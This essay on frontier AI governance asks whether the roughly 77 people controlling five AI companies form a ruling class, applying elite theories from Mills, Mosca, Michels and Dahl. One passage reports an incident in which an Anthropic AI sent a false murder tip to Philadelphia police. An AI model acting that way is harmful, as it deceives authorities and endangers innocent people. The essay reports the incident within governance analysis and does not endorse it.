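The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 did not agree to slow down. Donald Trump signed it with Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It is one page long and asks each company for four things:

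- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Under the accord, each company designates its own committee, so Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX could replace the directors who are supposed to provide independent oversight. The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a single method for testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

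The accord gives no public body the power to stop a release or punish a company that ignores it. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. He also talked about creating a committee of about ten people to oversee AI. The signatories left open the possibility of turning their commitments into law.

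The government became stricter with AI companies in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a new task force, Trump's Super Intelligence Force, told companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". However, requiring companies to report incidents doesn't give officials a say over the next model.

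### Which governments can block a model?

No American law requires a company to get federal approval before it releases a model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Even without such a law, American officials improvised regulation twice that summer because they feared cyberattacks, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

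A court could also restrict OpenAI's releases. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a judge to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, Asianet Newsable reported. If the judge agreed, a single judge in Florida would have more formal power over OpenAI's releases than the accord gives anyone in Washington.

The European Union has clearer powers, but they apply mostly after a release. Companies don't need the European Commission's permission to launch a model. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

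In China, the government can block some AI services before they launch. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Officials check political content as well as safety, so a refusal may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

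### A rule for counting outsiders

An outsider should count as directing frontier AI if they have blocked, delayed or changed a particular training run or release, and the company had to comply. The count should include only the people who made the decision, since otherwise a single order would add an entire ministry, and it should include them only for the model concerned.

| Outsider | Action or power | Include? |
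|---|---|---|
| American officials | Intervened over Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 | Yes, if they forced a change to a release |
| Florida judge | Could halt new OpenAI deployments | Only after granting the order |
| European Commission | Can restrict or recall a model | Only after using the power |
| Chinese regulators | Can refuse to register a public service | Yes, for services they have refused or changed |
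| Italy's data protection authority | Led OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 | Yes, for that service at that time |
| Outside evaluators | Can inspect models and publish findings | No |
| Cloud companies | Can restrict a customer's computing power | Only if this stops or changes a training run or release |
| Rival companies | Put pressure on one another's schedules | No |

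For the five American companies, the rule would probably add fewer than ten people in 2026, mainly the officials behind the two summer interventions. This is a guess, because the number depends on how much difference those officials made and how many of them had to agree.

The rule misses people who influence a company without giving it orders. A company might remove a feature before launch because it expects the European Commission to object, and no commissioner would appear in the count. Bachrach and Baratz criticised Dahl's study of New Haven for the same kind of omission. But it would be worse to include everyone whose objections a company might anticipate, because the list would contain most of the world's regulators and every large customer.

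## Do the counts show that a ruling class is forming?

An elite is a set of people in powerful positions, whereas a class is a lasting group whose members share an economic position and keep it, usually by passing it on. Frontier AI certainly has an elite, as does any organisation that needs managers. It consists of the 77 or so people with a final vote or a power of approval. Whether they are becoming a class depends on what they own and who succeeds them.

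### What is left when the job goes

*The Power Elite* (Mills, 1956) argues that power comes from the position a person holds in a large institution. Mills thought the hundred most powerful people in America would be powerless without their posts and the staff and money that went with them.

AI companies have since tried this on a small scale. Demis Hassabis lost most of his authority over Google's models when he gave up his job. Mark Zuckerberg would lose much less, since he could use his votes to take his job back, so by this measure he could belong to a class. If Anthropic's board dismissed Dario Amodei, he would still have shares worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Sam Altman would leave OpenAI with almost nothing from it if he still owns no shares, which by the same measure puts him in an elite rather than a class.

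Mills avoided the phrase "ruling class" because, he argued, "class" is an economic term and "rule" a political one, so using it assumes that an economic class governs politically. The 77 have authority over AI models, but even proof that they had become a class would not show that they govern a country.

Goertzel's *Theoretical Models in Political Sociology* explains that theories of elites developed partly in opposition to Karl Marx's theory of classes. A writer's choice between "elite" and "class" therefore often shows which side of that dispute the writer takes.

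### Why a few people end up in charge

The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca argued that a minority rules every society because a small group can organise itself more easily than a large one. He also thought that this minority is a smaller share of the population in larger societies.

Robert Michels, a sociologist and former socialist, looked for the same pattern in socialist parties and trade unions, where belief in equality should have made it hardest to find. Some of these groups tried hard to prevent it. In the early days of the Italian farm workers' movement, a leader needed four fifths of the votes to be elected, and needed written authority signed by every member before negotiating with employers.

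Michels (1966) argues in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, that these rules didn't last. Ten thousand members can't meet and debate every decision, so they appoint delegates. As the work becomes more technical, the delegates get better at it, and the members can no longer judge the delegates' work. Leaders who began as unpaid volunteers become professionals, and eventually the members can't remove them. Michels concluded that organization inevitably leads to oligarchy.

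Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, accepts that organisations give great power to those at the top but denies that this is inevitable. Members can take some of it back through unions, parties or cooperatives.

AI companies had no internal democracy to lose, since their employees never elected the chief executive. But if Michels was right, organisations of every kind end up with a few people in charge, and a company with 5,000 employees would do so even if it had started as a cooperative. A small number of people at the top is therefore poor evidence that a ruling class is forming.

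### Classes based on office or knowledge

Milovan Djilas was vice-president of communist Yugoslavia before he turned against the system. In *The New Class* (1957), he argued that communist officials had become a class without legally owning anything. They decided how to use state property and who benefited from it, which he considered effectively the same as owning it.

That description partly fits OpenAI's directors and Altman, who control enormous assets that mostly belong to others. But Djilas's officials belonged to a single party with a monopoly on power. OpenAI's directors have rivals, and in 2023 the company's staff and largest investor forced the board to reverse a decision within five days.

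The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner thought that knowledge could support a new class. In *The Future of Intellectuals and the Rise of the New Class* (1979), he described education as a form of capital that earns its owner an income and that the owner keeps when changing jobs. This fits the technical leads better than the directors. David Silver could raise $1.1 billion for a start-up because of his knowledge and reputation. But a pretraining expert still needs chips, which someone else usually owns.

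In *On the Ruling Class*, an extract from the English translation of his book, Mosca (1939) doubted that learning alone brings power. He wrote that even in advanced societies, the practical uses of learning matter more politically than the learning itself.

Frank Parkin, a British sociologist, instead defined classes by how they keep other people out, which he called social closure, in *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979). A group at the top excludes others mainly through property and qualifications, and groups lower down try to win some of what it has. The special share held by Anthropic's founders is an example of exclusion through property, and the DeepMind staff who want a union are an example of a lower group trying to gain more.

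Parkin also noticed that a group can renew itself by picking successors who meet its standards, whoever their parents are. A study that looked only for members' sons and daughters would miss this.

### Five tests

Together these theories suggest five tests.

| Test | Evidence for a class | Evidence against | Can a headcount supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The number in charge stays level or falls while the industry grows | The number grows with the industry | Yes, if someone repeats it with the same cut-off |
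| Concentration | A few people hold most of the votes or computing power, or hold posts at several companies | Rivals hold similar shares, and nobody holds two posts | Partly; it also needs names and shares |
| Exchange of people | Leaders move between companies at the same rank | Leaders stay put or come from elsewhere | No; it needs career histories |
| Closure to newcomers | New leaders come from the same few employers, schools or families | Outsiders regularly reach the top | No; it needs names from at least two dates, and their careers |
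| Passing on advantage | Children or chosen successors take over posts, votes and fortunes | Others compete for them afresh | No; it needs a second generation |

The last test matters most, because a group that can't keep its advantages beyond one set of office-holders isn't a class by the definition above.

### Dye's 5,778 people and Rothkopf's 6,000

Thomas Dye used the positional method in his repeated counts of the American elite. He listed the institutions that together controlled about half the resources in each of a dozen fields, such as industry, banking, the media, universities and government, and counted the people in their top posts. For the presidency of George W. Bush, he counted 5,778 people in 7,314 posts (*Who's Running America? The Bush Restoration*, 2002). There were 1,536 more posts than people, so at most 27 per cent of those people can have held more than one post.

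A teaching text on the University of Delaware's website, also called *The Power Elite*, gives similar figures for separate fields. Fewer than 250 people held the most influential posts in the federal government, and about 200 ran the three main television networks and most of the national newspaper chains. A list of today's media leaders drawn from the same kinds of institutions would miss Zuckerberg.

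David Rothkopf, a consultant and former American trade official, counted the world's elite in *Superclass* (2008). He found a little over 6,000 people who could regularly influence millions of lives in more than one country, including presidents, financiers, generals and religious leaders. That was about one person in a million, and such a round ratio may reflect where he chose to stop. He discussed many of these people but didn't publish the full list, so others can't check his count as they could check Dye's.

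The two totals are close only by coincidence. If both men had used the same cut-off, almost the entire world elite would have been American. According to the textbook chapter *Theories of Power and Society*, Domhoff puts the ruling class at the richest 0.5 to 1 per cent of the population, which would be 1.7 to 3.4 million people in today's United States.

| Count | People | Roughly one person in | What gets someone included |
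|---|---|---|---|
| Domhoff | 1.7 to 3.4 million | 100 to 200 Americans | Wealth |
| Dye | 5,778 | 50,000 Americans | A top post in a major institution |
| Rothkopf | a little over 6,000 | a million people worldwide | Influence across borders, as he judged it |
| Five AI companies | at most about 77 | 100 million people worldwide | A final vote or a power of approval |

The last row looks the most alarming mainly because it covers only five companies in one industry. A count for the five largest makers of aircraft engines would probably be about as small. Mills made the general point in 1956 that an elite shrinks to a tiny circle as you raise the line for membership and disappears if you lower it far enough.

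A smaller group at the top does not necessarily have more power, even within a single company. If OpenAI cut its board from nine directors to five, dismissing Altman would take three votes instead of five. Each director's vote would count for more, but the board as a whole would have the same power as before. At xAI, all 11 of Elon Musk's co-founders left in three years, and his control of the company hardly changed.

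Small groups do have one real advantage, which is that their members can get to know each other. A group of n people contains

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

possible pairs. For 77 people that is 2,926, and for Dye's 5,778 it is about 16.7 million. The people who direct frontier AI could plausibly all meet in one room, which Dye's could not. But a room that holds everyone is useful to a class only if its members have something to arrange there.

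A trend would be more informative than any single total. The Information showed more than 30 people with power at OpenAI in both January and July 2026, while the company was growing from about 4,000 employees towards 8,000. Under the size test, a stable number at the top of a fast-growing company is evidence of a class, but here it is weak evidence, because six months is a short time and the same editors decided both times how far down the hierarchy to go.

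### From Morgan's bankers to OpenAI's general

Mills recounts that early in the twentieth century, men connected with the banker J. P. Morgan held 341 directorships in 112 companies, a concentration that came from the same people sitting on many boards. Nothing similar has appeared in frontier AI. No one identified as having a final vote at one of the five companies also has one at another.

The law explains much of this. In 1914, not long after a congressional committee had exposed Morgan's directorships, Congress passed the Clayton Act, which generally forbids anyone to be a director of two large competing companies. Without that law, the lack of shared directors would be good evidence that the AI companies are separate camps, but it may only show that they are complying with the law.

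Mills cared more about people who moved between the top of business, government and the military, and he put them at the core of the power elite. A general who joins a company's board is one example, and Paul Nakasone did that when he joined OpenAI's board after leading US Cyber Command. Ben Bernanke went from the Federal Reserve to Anthropic's trust, though not directly. Chris Liddell, an Anthropic director, was a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House, and Musk ran a government cost-cutting programme for part of 2025.

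These four are among the 77, and there may be others. So the kind of exchange Mills described exists, but most of the moves are from public office into AI companies. He would have found the case for a ruling class stronger if AI executives were also taking over ministries and military commands.

Headcounts also leave out how unequal the shares are. Economists and political scientists deal with this by calculating an effective number of holders,

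N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where each s is one holder's share of the total. Suppose five companies each had a fifth of the computing power available for frontier research. N would be five. If one company had 60 per cent and the other four had 10 per cent each, N would fall to 2.5, although there would still be five companies and five chief executives.

The formula works less well for votes. Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta, but that gives him full control over who runs it.

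### Is it one circle of people?

Thirteen of the 20 senior people whose careers are public have worked at OpenAI or helped found it. This seems to be strong evidence of a single group whose members move easily between companies.

Most of the links to OpenAI come from one event, the joint departure of Anthropic's founders. They are seven of the nine people in the sample who used to be at OpenAI and are now elsewhere. Without Anthropic, the share of people outside OpenAI who have a link to it falls from 56 to 22 per cent. Only Musk and Shengjia Zhao remain, out of nine people at Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have a common origin because of one split, which is different from companies regularly exchanging people.

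Researchers move between companies more freely. Noam Shazeer went from Google to OpenAI and John Jumper from Google to Anthropic, and about 40 per cent of the people on a leaked list of Meta's new recruits had come from OpenAI. These moves need to be compared with a baseline, because if only five American companies do a kind of work, anyone who changes jobs and wants to keep doing it in America has four places to go. Frequent moves could therefore mean that the employers share an outlook, or only that there are few of them.

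Shared careers also don't show whom people will serve. Mills warned against inferring people's policies from their social origins, because a man from a poor family may work energetically for the rich, and a man from a rich family may do the same for the poor.

### New leaders from old companies

Turnover seems to be the best evidence that a ruling class is not forming. Nine of the 20 took their present posts in 2024 or later.

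The posts change hands quickly, but seven of the nine people who took them already worked at one of the five companies. The other two were Alexandr Wang, who came to Meta from his own company, Scale AI, and Michael Nicolls, who came to xAI from SpaceX's Starlink business.

Turnover and closure are separate things, and a high rate of one can hide the other. If a fifth of the posts changed hands each year at random, only about 11 per cent of the original holders would be left after ten years, since

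0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

The group could be almost entirely new and still be closed, if all the replacements came from the same few companies.

It was much harder to rise in the German Socialist Party, the organisation Michels studied. Members of eight or ten years' standing often still counted as "young", and newcomers with ideas had to wait. Wang was 28 when Meta put him in charge of its AI. No AI company has a comparable waiting period for talented people, though the price of chips may keep out more of them than seniority did.

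Michels also described how established leaders absorb movements they can't suppress. When young German socialists began to organise, the party and the unions were at first suspicious, then set up a committee to guide them, on which the young had four of the 12 seats. Google's investment in Discovery Loop, the company Jeff Dean and his colleagues left to start, looks a little like this. Google lost some of its best researchers and gained a stake in whatever they build. But the founders took the money voluntarily, and investing in a company doesn't automatically give Google control of it.

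Easy entry is hard to interpret this early. Mosca noted that in newly colonised countries, which had no ready-made ruling class, it was very easy to join the ruling class while it was forming. Easy entry today could therefore mean either that a class is in its first years or that there is no class at all. The same figures in 2040 would be much stronger evidence of whether one had formed.

### Founders and their successors

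Mosca wrote that "all ruling classes tend to become hereditary in fact if not in law." He thought this happened because children who grow up around important business learn how to handle it and know people who can help, not because talent runs strongly in families. Even open examinations favour families that can pay for years of preparation.

Nobody can observe this yet in frontier AI. All five chief executives are under 56, and Google, the oldest of the five companies, was founded only in 1998. A second generation may be decades away. Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic are brother and sister, but they co-founded the company, and neither inherited a post from the other.

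Some mechanisms for passing on control already exist and can be examined. Founder LLC's rules refer to the founders' successors, so control may outlast the seven people who now have it. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust choose their own new members. Parkin described this kind of renewal, in which existing members select people who meet their standards.

Special shares can preserve a family's voting power for generations. Henry Ford's descendants still have about 40 per cent of the votes in his company through a separate class of shares, more than 120 years after he founded it. Zuckerberg controls Meta through a similar class of shares.

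Even if Anthropic's founders honour their pledge to give away most of their shares, their children could still be very rich, though not rich enough to buy control of a frontier laboratory.

Mosca thought that ruling classes fall when the abilities that brought them to power stop mattering. The Venetian nobility declined once its members no longer commanded galleys and traded at sea. A class of AI experts could decline much faster, since the experts are building machines to do their own work, though the owners of those machines would be less likely to lose power.

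### Eleven owners and 66 office-holders

One reading is that a ruling class is beginning to form. A few people, many of whom once worked together, control a technology that other industries increasingly depend on. Some have become extremely rich from it, and several have enough votes that no outside shareholder can outvote them. New leaders come mostly from the same companies. Their children are too young to inherit anything, as would be expected after only five or ten years.

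The other reading of the same facts is that these people are rival office-holders in a young industry. They hire away each other's staff, launch competing models within days of each other and often lose their jobs. Many also say that competition leaves them little choice, but that claim is probably the weakest evidence for this reading, because Domhoff observes that the rich and corporate leaders commonly claim to be powerless.

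I think the evidence fits the second reading for most of the 77 and the first for a few. Protected votes and very large fortunes belong mainly to 11 people: Zuckerberg, Musk, Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Anthropic's seven founders. Most of the other 66 or so hold jobs that someone else can remove them from. They may be wealthy, but they lose their authority over AI when they leave the job.

Four of the 11 were already among the richest people in the world before frontier AI became a large business. Only Anthropic's founders owe their positions to frontier AI, and they have most likely joined an existing class of very large shareholders. Domhoff distinguishes members of the upper class from hired corporate leaders who are not yet in it, and the AI companies have both. Early employees with valuable shares may be moving from the second group to the first, but no published list shows how many.

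### Dahl's objection

Even the 11 may have less power than their votes suggest. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, Dahl (1958) argued that being able to control something is different from actually controlling it. He pointed out that American generals could set up a dictatorship if they and their troops all wanted one, but it doesn't follow that they run the country. What a group achieves depends on both its potential for control and its potential for unity, so a weaker group can beat a stronger one if only the weaker group acts together.

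A headcount measures at best the first of these. It can show that Page and Brin could replace Google's chief executive, but not whether they have ever influenced a training run.

Dahl illustrates the point in his later book on New Haven, where he says that one rich man may collect paintings while another collects politicians. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book, says that confusing potential with actual power is perhaps the most common basic error in this field.

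Dahl argued that anyone who claims a ruling elite exists should define the group clearly, find a fair sample of important decisions in which it wanted something different from other groups, and show that it regularly got its way. He was also wary of theories that no evidence could disprove. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can say that hidden leaders do, and if those don't either, that others stand behind them.

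Nobody has met the second condition for frontier AI. Most of the known disputes were between people in the 77, as when OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, or between a leader and an employee, as when Jerry Tworek asked for more computing power. These disputes can show who prevailed inside one company, but not that the leaders of all five companies prevail as a group over governments or the public.

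### Decisions that nobody takes

Bachrach and Baratz replied to Dahl that powerful people can also keep a question from being asked, for example by limiting debate to matters that don't threaten them. Some years earlier, Mills had made the related point that when people in command posts fail to decide, that failure is itself an act, and it often has greater consequences than the decisions they do make.

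In frontier AI, for example, none of the five companies' published safety rules requires a named person to approve an ordinary training run before it starts. A run can therefore go ahead without anyone formally considering whether it should be stopped on safety grounds. Under Dahl's method there is no dispute to study. Bachrach and Baratz would ask who benefits from the lack of such a rule and whether anyone has prevented one.

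Their approach has its own weakness, which Debnam (1975) pointed out in *Nondecisions and Power*. It doesn't distinguish questions that someone has secretly suppressed from questions that customs and institutions merely discourage. Suppose nobody at a company proposes a year's pause. The chief executive may have made it clear that such a proposal would end a career, or the staff may simply be used to launching a model every few months. In the first case the chief executive has exercised power, but in the second there may be no such person to count.

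In *Neo-Pluralism*, Manley goes further and argues that Dahl's kind of theory can't account for the real inequalities in American politics and the economy. This is a fair reason not to treat a lack of recorded victories as proof that power is widely shared. But inequality alone doesn't show who decided what, so it can't replace the evidence Dahl asked for.

Better records can sometimes settle the matter, and New Haven is the best example. In 1975 Dahl gave Domhoff his original interviews. Domhoff reanalysed them, carried out new ones and used documents Dahl had not been able to see. He concluded that landowners and their allies had dominated the city after all. About 40 years after the decisions Dahl had studied, the papers of the mayor and his chief aide became available. They showed that Yale University had played an even larger part in obtaining federal money than Domhoff had thought.
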